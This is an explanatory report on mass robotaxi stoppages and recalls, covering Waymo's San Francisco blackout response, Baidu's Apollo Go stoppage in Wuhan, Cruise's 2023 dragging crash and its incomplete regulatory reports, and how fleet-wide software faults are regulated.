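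Doubling the staff to 140 would cut the wait from 6.4 minutes to about 40 seconds, but the extra assistants would have little to do on most days. The original 70 assistants could also keep up with the requests if the cars drove for 11 minutes between requests instead of four.

Waymo's fleet had grown to more than 4,000 cars by late 2026, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. With the same invented times, a fleet of that size would make about 66 requests a minute on an ordinary day, leaving 70 assistants with almost no spare capacity.

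### What went wrong

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. A Waymo car was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm, more than three and a half hours before the suspension, and by 3 pm Waymo knew that the power cut had reached its own facilities. One blocked street was weak evidence that hundreds of cars would soon need help. But even after the requests surged, Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend service, much longer than the queue in the example takes to form.

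Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the federal road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit requirements when their fleets grow beyond a certain size. Both proposals make sense because a bigger fleet can produce a bigger surge in requests for help. Backup staff would be expensive, and companies could not safely save money by sharing them, because one blackout could leave every company's cars needing help at the same time.

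William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed the rules and the public's distrust of robots. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service, but that regulators had required a 5G connection. A 5G requirement would not explain why the cars sent so many confirmation requests. Waymo itself had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment. After the blackout, it said it was adapting them to a larger fleet.

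Riggs has a better case when he argues that the cars should rely less on people. The cars crossed thousands of dark junctions, and many of their requests for help may have been unnecessary. But Waymo has not said how many of those crossings assistants approved. The Taxi Workers Alliance also cited online posts by people who said they saw Waymo cars drive through dark junctions without stopping. Such posts are weak evidence, but a car that never requests help can do something more dangerous than block a lane.

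The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered three possible causes of the jams: lost communications, cars not accepting suggestions from assistants, and a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that a company may struggle to clear such a jam if its system treats each car as independent.

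Suppose six cars are waiting in line at a dark junction, and the fourth car's request reaches an assistant first. The assistant confirms that the junction is safe, but three other cars are blocking the fourth, which may have to ask again when it reaches the junction. A system that recognised the line would answer the front car first and might get all six moving with fewer requests.

A quarter of the incidents the city counted involved more than one Waymo car, and the Taxi Workers Alliance submitted a photograph of at least ten in a line on Broadway. In those places the surge had partly become a cascade, with one stopped car holding up the next. More assistants would shorten the wait, but they could still waste time on cars that were blocked by others.

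Smith also wants the industry's definition of a minimal-risk stop to include a minimum standard. He argues that if a car pauses in moving traffic where a human driver would not, it may belong in a lower category of automation.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had a system for marking a region as blacked out. The system informs cars that an outage is why the traffic lights are dark, so they send fewer requests to assistants. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said at the March hearing that cars in such a region do not need to contact an assistant about dark lights at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

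However, if someone marks the wrong region, hundreds of cars could skip a useful check. The message also has to reach the cars, so it would be least reliable in a blackout that took down the mobile network.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that Waymo apologised for the hotline failure and said it now keeps a line open during large events. The company also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. But it would not tell the city's legislators when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster replies.

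The city's firefighters and police had to deal with some of the stopped cars. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city found at least four such incidents. Waymo and the city agreed at the hearing that Waymo relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars.

### The state and federal response

The CPUC, which licenses driverless taxi services together with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), was already reviewing its rules when the blackout happened. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo published the figures for cars and stops three weeks later. It argued that the blackout raised no issue the CPUC's review needed to address and opposed any required response time for customer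 support.

The city wanted the CPUC and the DMV to make each company write an emergency plan suited to its fleet's size, consult local agencies about it, and test it with them in exercises. It also asked for the place and duration of every long stop. Without these details, the city cannot tell whether a car blocked a fire station's exit or a quiet side street.

The DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on the events of December:

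- Companies must respond to calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds.
- When local emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.
- Remote assistants must meet standards for qualifications and training.
- Companies must report cars that become immobilised.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, where and how fast its cars drive, and the weather they drive in.
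- Police can issue the company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The power to close an area comes from a 2024 state law, so not all of the provisions were a reaction to the blackout.

The 30-second rule addresses the 53-minute call, but a person who answers at once may still be unable to move the car. The two-minute rule requires a company to send an instruction, but a boxed-in car cannot follow it. The city had sent two messages about Grant Avenue before its dispatcher reported the car blocking the street.

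The DMV's announcement mentions training for remote assistants but no minimum number per car. If the rules set no such number, a company could have well-trained assistants and still have far too few in a blackout. The power to limit fleet size could help, provided the DMV knew how much spare capacity a company had.

The federal government has done less about remote assistance. In a letter published in March 2026, Senator Ed Markey urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate the practice, after finding that companies' standards for their remote assistants varied widely (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

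On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency responders. The letter describes cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare and called the inability to deal with them a "functional insufficiency". It planned to meet the developers by the end of the month and warned that it would use its enforcement powers if they did not fix serious problems. But the letter sets no deadline for a fix and does not mention remote assistance or how many people should provide it.

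### The stoppages of July and November 2026

Four days before NHTSA's letter, Waymo cars again blocked streets in San Francisco, this time in the traffic after the Fourth of July fireworks. Some apparently ran out of battery power while stuck in the crowd (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Waymo staff and local authorities, mainly the fire department, needed several hours to reach and clear the cars.

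The cars were stuck because their batteries were empty, not because of the traffic lights, so the blackout software could not have helped. Assistants could not have moved the cars either, however quickly they answered. People had to reach the cars in person, and those people were stuck in the same traffic.

Charging was another shared weakness. Waymo's San Francisco service had relied mainly on a single depot in the south-east of its area, according to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a study of managing electric robotaxi fleets. A car on the far side of the city needs enough charge for the trip back and any traffic jam on the way. Waymo could have called in cars with low batteries before the fireworks ended, since the date and the crowds were predictable.

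On 18 November heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo began tracking the storm hours before it arrived, put fewer cars on the road and stayed in contact with emergency agencies, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo suspended service at about 11 am. The mayor said that at least five cars were stranded. One passenger sat in a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff moved the car into the right-hand lane.

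Waymo's management had improved since the blackout, but the cars still stopped in traffic when they met a hazard they could not handle. Five cars is far fewer than the 63 that people had to retrieve in December, but the comparison is rough. Fewer cars were out, and unlike the blackout, the flooding did not give cars a reason to request help at every junction in a third of the city.

Waymo had also tried before to fix how its cars handle water. In May it recalled almost its whole fleet after a car drove into a flooded road in Texas, and another car later did the same in Atlanta despite a software update, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026). Stopping before the water is safer for the passenger than driving into it, but a car that stops in the only dry lane blocks other traffic.

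Waymo acted earlier when the next storm approached. After several days of talks with the city, it suspended service at 4 am on 23 November, before the worst weather, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). It had also paused for a flash flood warning on Christmas Day 2025, five days after the blackout. Keeping the cars off the road prevents a stoppage even if their software cannot handle the hazard, but passengers lose the service when other transport may also be failing.

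Pausing the fleet early works for storms because forecasters can predict them. An earthquake would strike without warning, while cars were on the road with passengers on board. It could damage streets, put out the traffic lights and cut off the mobile network all at once, and the cars might never receive their instructions for driving in a blackout.

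## The Wuhan robotaxi stoppage of March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China, and could not move. In San Francisco, most of the stopped cars drove on after overloaded remote assistants answered them. The Wuhan cars probably lost contact with the computers that support the whole fleet, although Baidu had not confirmed this by early September.

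Apollo Go began in 2021. Wuhan is its largest fully driverless service area in China, covering 3,000 square kilometres, according to FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese financial news site.

### The evening of 31 March

The first cars stopped at 8:57 pm, according to a police notice reported in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). They stopped on main roads and elevated expressways, some in fast lanes, with their hazard lights flashing. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that some cars blocked the main lanes of the Third Ring expressway for more than 30 minutes. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) described passengers stranded for hours.

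One passenger's car jerked as it set off, then turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed a message that the driving system had a fault and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within about 20 seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The passenger then opened the door and left. Another passenger pressed the button several times, but the system cut off each call. He rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to iFeng Tech (2026).

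Apollo Go's staff seem to have known little about the stoppage. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes an agent who knew of no widespread fault and needed a vehicle number to look into a problem. The app still showed stranded passengers' trips as normal. But police began receiving calls at around 9 pm, within minutes of the first stops, according to EVMagz.

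Singh reported in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that the car doors worked, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Officers and Baidu employees went to deal with the cars. A passenger on an elevated road had to choose between walking beside moving traffic and staying in a car that another vehicle might hit. A human taxi driver could at least have put a warning triangle behind the car.

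### Collisions, injuries and the number of cars

The police said nobody was hurt. Wang mentions videos of rear-ended cars, and Internet Info Agency also reported rear-end collisions, but EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) states that there were no accidents.

The police statement, as Reuters (2026) reported it, rules out injuries but not damaged cars, so minor collisions would fit both the statement and the videos. The police also made the statement within hours, too early to include injuries noticed the next morning, such as a stiff neck. But the reports of collisions may all come from the same few videos.

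The count of 100 cars is rough too. Reuters took the figure of "at least 100" from a traffic police officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. Internet Info Agency wrote "up to 100", and ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) mentions reports of hundreds. Baidu could determine the exact number from its records, but none of these reports includes a figure from the company.

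Sources also disagree about the size of the fleet. Singh reports more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan alone. A Bloomberg article on The Edge Singapore's website gives only "hundreds" for the whole service, across more than a dozen cities. The lower figure may be out of date or leave out cars that were not in regular use.

Knowing the size of the fleet would help identify the cause. If 100 cars out of 1,000 stopped, investigators should look for something those cars shared and the other 900 lacked, such as a software version or a part of the city. If the local fleet had only 150 cars, a failure in a service that all of them used would be more likely. The number of cars on the road at 8:57 pm would be more useful still, since parked cars could not block traffic.

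### What is known about the cause

The only official finding is a preliminary one by the Wuhan police, who attributed the stoppage to a "system failure". That term could cover many causes, such as a bad update or a broken server.

Press reports are more specific about the cause. iFeng Tech described a failure of Apollo Go's cloud system, and experts cited by Internet Info Agency suspected a break in communication. An industry insider told The Paper that an unexpected event had probably triggered the cars' safety self-checks, causing each car to make a minimal-risk stop. ChinaEVHome attributes this explanation to the authorities, but FintecDaily attributes it to the insider, and the police notice does not appear to contain it.

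Some details support the press account. The flashing hazard lights suggest that the cars still controlled themselves, and the app might well have kept showing normal trips if Baidu's servers had stopped receiving data from the cars. One passenger's emergency call got through quickly, so the mobile network was probably working there, and the fault may have been in Baidu's own systems. The reports mention stopped cars only in Wuhan, which suggests a local cause, such as a regional server or an update sent only to that city.

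If this account is right, a common-cause failure stopped the cars, and a demand surge followed because passengers all needed the same phone lines and recovery crews. Extra remote assistants would have helped in San Francisco, but in Wuhan they could not have moved a car that had lost its connection.

Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it was investigating the cause and would publish its findings. By July, neither Baidu nor the government had given details, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in The Straits Times. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

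### Why a hundred stops are worse than one

It makes sense for a robotaxi to stop when it loses contact with its operator, because nobody can then guide it through a confusing junction or intervene if its software is faulty. If one car stops, other drivers steer around it until a recovery crew arrives. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr argued that when dozens stop together, they can endanger a whole city's traffic, according to the South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026).

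The danger grows faster than the number of cars that stop at once, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company has ten recovery crews, and each needs 30 minutes to reach a stopped car and drive it away. If 100 cars stop on 100 different evenings, each stands in the road for 30 minutes, for a total of 3,000 minutes. If all 100 stop at once, the crews clear ten cars every half-hour, so the last ten stand there for five hours. The average wait is then 165 minutes, and the total is 16,500 minutes.

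If the risk of a collision depends on how long cars stand in traffic, the single evening is 5.5 times as dangerous as the 100 separate ones. The true ratio could well be higher, because the stopped cars would also delay the crews. Two cars stopped side by side can also block a road that either alone would have left open, and fast traffic then comes up behind an unexpected queue.

### Alternatives to stopping in the lane

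A car that loses its link could leave the traffic lane before it stops, finish its trip under its own control, or wait a while before stopping so that the fleet does not halt all at once. All of these require working sensors, brakes, steering and driving software on board. The car must distinguish a lost link from an onboard fault, because a car that can no longer detect the road should not keep driving.

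To leave the lane, the car must judge the traffic beside and behind it and change lanes without anyone's approval. It also needs a stored map of shoulders, lay-bys and exits. On an elevated road without a shoulder, the nearest safe place may be several kilometres away. Crews would still have to collect the cars, but most of the cars would no longer block traffic.

Finishing the trip is best for passengers if all goes well. But the car would have to handle everything on the route without remote assistance, including roadworks missing from its map. It could not receive a police order to avoid a street. If the fleet had just received a dangerous update, Baidu could not call the cars back. A compromise would let each car drive on for a limited time or distance, then park and take no new passengers.

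Disconnected cars cannot coordinate the order in which they stop unless they can communicate directly. Each car could instead wait a random time before stopping. Suppose 100 cars have delays spread evenly over an hour. If the link returns after 12 minutes, only about 20 cars will have stopped. If it stays down all evening, all 100 will stop within the hour, but the ten crews can clear only 20 in that time. Random delays therefore help mainly with short outages, and every car must be able to drive safely until its delay ends.

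The best response to a lost connection depends on how well the cars drive alone, which outsiders cannot judge for Apollo Go. For a car with working sensors and software, pulling out of the lane seems the safest default, because it clears the road and requires less independent driving than finishing the trip. Stopping immediately is risky even for a single vehicle. Mining trucks that lost their links, for example, have braked and left their lanes. A disconnected car also cannot tell whether others are disconnected, so its builder should choose a rule that is safe even if every car follows it at the same time.

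### The suspension, the permit freeze and the return

Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April. Later that month the authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences. EFE, citing Bloomberg, reported that companies could not add driverless cars to their fleets, begin new pilot projects or expand to new cities. Three government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, met officials from cities with robotaxis and demanded a full safety review and closer supervision.

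The freeze also affected companies whose cars had not stopped. This was reasonable while nobody knew the cause, because other fleets might have depended on remote systems in the same way. But these companies suffered for Baidu's failure, and they gained little from the review if they never learned what had gone wrong. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* noted that robotaxi companies' share prices fell.

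The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. One of the first went to Momenta, a Chinese company that wanted to run trials in Shenzhen.

The Wuhan service has partly resumed. From early July, residents posted videos of Apollo Go cars on the streets, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, passengers could reportedly order rides in Hanyang, Caidian and the economic development zone. A month later, FintecDaily found that passengers in the development zone completed trips, but some in Caidian could place an order and then waited a long time without getting a car.

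The reopened districts are outside the busiest parts of the city, so another stoppage there would probably block fewer people. Like a staged rollout, the partial return limits the harm from any remaining fault, but it may not reveal a server fault that appears only when many more cars are running.

### The national safety standard

China has also issued its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026. It applies to Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over, and to Level 4 vehicles such as robotaxis, which need no driver within their service area. IGARR's *China* (2026) described a version of the standard on 26 March, five days before the Wuhan stoppage, so the standard did not originate as a response to it.

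The industry ministry completed the draft for approval in June and invited comments from 17 to 24 June, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). The government issued the final standard on 30 July, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). That guide is unofficial, was made with the help of language models, and advises readers to check the official documents. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary one from 2024.

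Under the new standard, an automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. The standard defines when and how a vehicle must make a minimal-risk manoeuvre, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must manage safety throughout a vehicle's life, submit safety documents for review, and pass tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. TechNode reported in September that the final text also covers remote assistance.

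None of these summaries explains what a car must do when it loses its connection. A self-published article on Sina Auto (2026) claims that the June draft barred Level 4 cars from relying mainly on remote takeover and required them to move out of the way, if they could, before stopping. Such a rule would address the apparent problem in Wuhan. But the article is an unofficial reading of a draft, and the ministry's account of the final standard in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) does not mention the rule.

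Comparing a robotaxi with a human driver could still help. A competent driver whose phone loses its signal does not stop in the fast lane, so an examiner could reasonably fail a car that does. But a hundred human drivers would almost never stop in the same minute, and testing one car cannot show that the rest of its fleet would stop with it. That would require disconnecting many cars at once, at least in simulation.

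One of Baidu's Apollo companies helped draft the standard, along with 18 vehicle manufacturers and several other firms. Baidu's engineers probably know more than most about how such fleets fail. The company also has an interest in avoiding expensive requirements, such as extra equipment for driving without a connection.

A draft revision of China's road traffic law, published in August 2026, would clarify who is responsible for what a driverless car does on the road. The manufacturer or importer would answer for traffic violations committed while the car drives itself. The police could obtain the car's data after a crash, and the authorities could suspend automated systems that endanger traffic. The draft had not become law by late November.

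Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require companies to send someone to a stuck driverless car within 15 minutes. If 100 cars stopped together, a company would need close to 100 crews to comply. Shanghai also requires one remote safety officer for each car, or one for every three with special approval. Even with that approval, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need at least 334 officers on duty, and none of them could move a car that had lost its remote link.

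## Fleet recalls after Cruise

Baidu did not disclose the cause of the Wuhan stoppage for months. In the United States, companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and manufacturers must recall vehicles that have a safety defect. Both duties depend heavily on what the company knows and is willing to write down. The best-documented case began in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman about 20 feet (6 metres).

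### The crash of 2 October 2023

The fullest account is in Cruise (2024), a filing with the state regulator CPUC. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both of which Cruise commissioned.

At about 9:29 pm the woman walked into a junction against a "do not walk" signal and paused in the lane to the left of the Cruise car. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and its forecasts were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not predict that either would enter the Cruise car's lane. The car began braking a quarter of a second before impact and slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

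Exponent traced the dragging to what happened next:

1. To work out where the impact had occurred, the software used its last tracking data. The car's lidar had a view only of the woman's raised leg, so the data gave the wrong position.
2. The software classified the impact as a side collision. After a frontal collision it would have made an emergency stop, but after this type of side collision it was programmed to pull over.
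3. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them.
4. The left rear wheel turned out of step with the others. About four seconds after the car had set off again, the software treated this mismatch as a fault and stopped the car.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The program apparently ran as its engineers had written it, so any other Cruise car in that position would probably have done the same. The program directed the car out of its lane because it had assessed the collision incorrectly. This was more dangerous than stopping in the lane, although leaving the lane would have been safer in Wuhan.

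### What Cruise told the regulators

Some people saw signs of the dragging that night. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car finally stopped. According to Cruise's interview notes, one remote assistant had seen and heard "bumps" and another had seen the car pulling over, but nobody interviewed them until more than a week later. An engineer worked out what had happened from the remote assistance data and told colleagues at 3:45 am. By 7 am, more than 100 employees had attended meetings where it was discussed.

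Cruise's managers were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. Staff briefed officials by playing a 45-second video and waiting for questions, without mentioning the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that a poor internet connection probably disrupted the video in meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's DMV. None of those officials asked about the dragging. That afternoon the city's transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly, had it replayed, and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath.

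California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a different account of its meeting, saying that the footage ended at the car's first stop and that the DMV learned of the later movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video, but a search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Either way, nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging. Two employees had heard second-hand that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed it.

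There is less room for dispute that Cruise's first two written reports omitted the dragging. Since 2021 NHTSA's standing general order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, the version that applied to Cruise required a report within one day and an update on the tenth. Companies were to give "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and his supervisors revised it without adding the missing fact. In the second report, Cruise stated that there were no updates, and Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that a lawyer had reviewed it. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report until 3 November, after pressure from GM. NHTSA revised the order in June 2025 and now allows five days to report the most serious crashes.

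NHTSA had received the full video on 3 October, so Cruise had not entirely hidden the dragging from the agency. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead. But ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

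These positions are hard to reconcile, although intending to influence is broader than intending to mislead, and companies sometimes settle charges to avoid a trial. Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm worked for both Cruise and GM. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't mention GM's. The report is therefore more useful for the messages and times it documents than for its conclusions about motives.

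### The suspension, the penalties and the end of Cruise

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave several grounds, including that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Three days after the suspension, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere. In November it recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems and announced an update that would have kept the car still after the collision.

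The financial penalties came later:

- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million for the incomplete reports.
- Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024). Under such an agreement, prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms.
- The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reported.

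These penalties total about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did much more damage, because it immediately ended the paid driverless service in San Francisco. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it.

NHTSA also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its software updates, mileage, traffic violations and safety measures. The order was for two years, and NHTSA could add a third. Regular reporting of this kind suits a uniform fleet well. But NHTSA obtained it only as part of a settlement, and GM ended the robotaxi business less than three months later. The standing general order covers crashes and does not require regular reports on software changes.

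### How a software recall works

Under American law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve driving software before it goes on the road. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must send NHTSA a report within five working days describing the defect, the number of vehicles, the history of the problem and the remedy. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, but the company usually decides to recall the vehicles first.

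American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off. Waymo issued a recall because some of its cars stopped correctly but then drove on too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted. The software had long contained a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes calculated that a stopped car was in the school bus's way and should move.

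| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to install a correction outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the correction on all affected cars in stages |
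| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report |

All 3,067 cars had the correction by the time Waymo announced the recall. Waymo owned them all, so it didn't have to notify customers or wait for them to visit a garage. The recall was therefore mainly a public record of the repair. It still had some value because it gave outsiders the cause, the dates and the number of cars.

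Two bodies inside Waymo made the main decisions, and Waymo tested its own correction. However, media reports prompted the federal investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). After a later recall, NHTSA (2026) sent Waymo a letter acknowledging the report and asking the company to check the details. Such a letter does not certify that the correction works. NHTSA can investigate an inadequate remedy, but no outside examiner has to test an update before the fleet uses it.

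A staged rollout could also have missed the school-bus fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault over seven weeks. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had tried the release on 5 per cent of the fleet for four weeks, those cars would have driven about 400,000 miles and, at that rate, had a 70 per cent chance of receiving no citations. Closer monitoring might have caught violations that police missed, but only if the trial cars met enough school buses.

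### Floods, construction zones and smoke

Three later recalls followed a similar course:

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Incidents that prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | On faster roads, cars might slow for deep floodwater but not stop | One empty car entered a flooded road |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Nearly 3,900 | Cars entered closed freeway construction zones | More than a dozen in California and Arizona |
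| Zoox, July 2026 | Its whole fleet | Software might fail to detect heavy smoke | One car entered a fire scene |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers software going back to March 2022, so the flooding fault, unlike the school-bus fault, had probably existed for four years. Comparing a new release with the old one can reveal behaviour that has become worse, as it did with school buses, but not a hazard that neither version handles. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive on the day of the flooding incident, but it was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report.

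Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, described cars that drove past ramp closures. Waymo had already suspended freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area and three other places after a passenger reported that a car had driven through an active freeway work zone, according to Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*. Suspending service only on freeways removed the risk immediately and left the rest of the service running.

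Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, recalled its fleet because of an incident on 20 June. Barmann (2026) reported in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* that heavy smoke hid a fire scene that had no cones around it. A Zoox car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed out after an employee gave it remote guidance. In *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*, Campbell (2026) linked the recall to NHTSA's recent demand that driverless cars behave better in emergencies.

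Zoox acted after one incident, whereas Waymo had more than a dozen before its construction-zone recall. Waymo also recalled its fleet after a single flooded road, so this difference does not make Zoox the more cautious company. It is reasonable to act on one incident in a uniform fleet because a program that misses a road closure may miss similar closures in every car that runs it, whereas we learn little about other drivers when one person misses a closure.

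### Faults that returned after a correction

Waymo's flooding problem returned in Atlanta despite a software update. The evidence about school buses is less clear. The school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Transport Topics. But the last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the correction, so some of the repeated violations may have involved cars with the old software.

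That explanation cannot account for a case from January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, described the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

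The car committed the same violation as before, but probably for a different reason. It had stopped correctly, then moved again after a human assistant answered its question wrongly. The December recall concerned the driving software, so it would not necessarily have covered the assistant's training, the wording of the question or the quality of the pictures on the assistant's screen. Checking whether a correction works would require testing the cars and the assistants together. The NTSB was still investigating when it published its preliminary account in March.

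### Licensing many drivers or auditing one program

Suppose 1 per cent of the people who pass a driving test are dangerous drivers. Among 4,000 new drivers, about 40 will be dangerous, and the number will rarely be far from that. Suppose instead that an auditor approves one program for 4,000 cars, with a 1 per cent chance that the program is dangerous. The average number of dangerous cars is again 40, but the actual number will be either zero or 4,000.

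An auditor of a fleet's shared program should therefore be much stricter than a driving examiner. This is also practical, because one thorough examination covers the whole fleet.

The Nissan's driver fled the San Francisco crash. If the police had caught him, he might have lost his licence, but every other Nissan driver would have kept theirs. The DMV's order, by contrast, stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars in California, including hundreds that had hit nobody. Stopping them all was fair if every car would have made the same mistake, but it would make less sense if the cause were a loose cable in one car. A regulator therefore needs to find out quickly whether the cars share a fault.

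Cars that run the same program also provide more evidence about its safety than any one person's driving could provide about theirs. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day covers 800,000 miles daily, which would take an American who drives 13,500 miles a year 59 years. Even a careful driver will never drive far enough to prove from experience that they are less likely than average to kill someone, but a fleet might drive far enough to show this about its program, provided that the program stays the same.

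### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death, and deaths occur independently at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of seeing none is about e⁻ⁿʳ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

e⁻ⁿʳ = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

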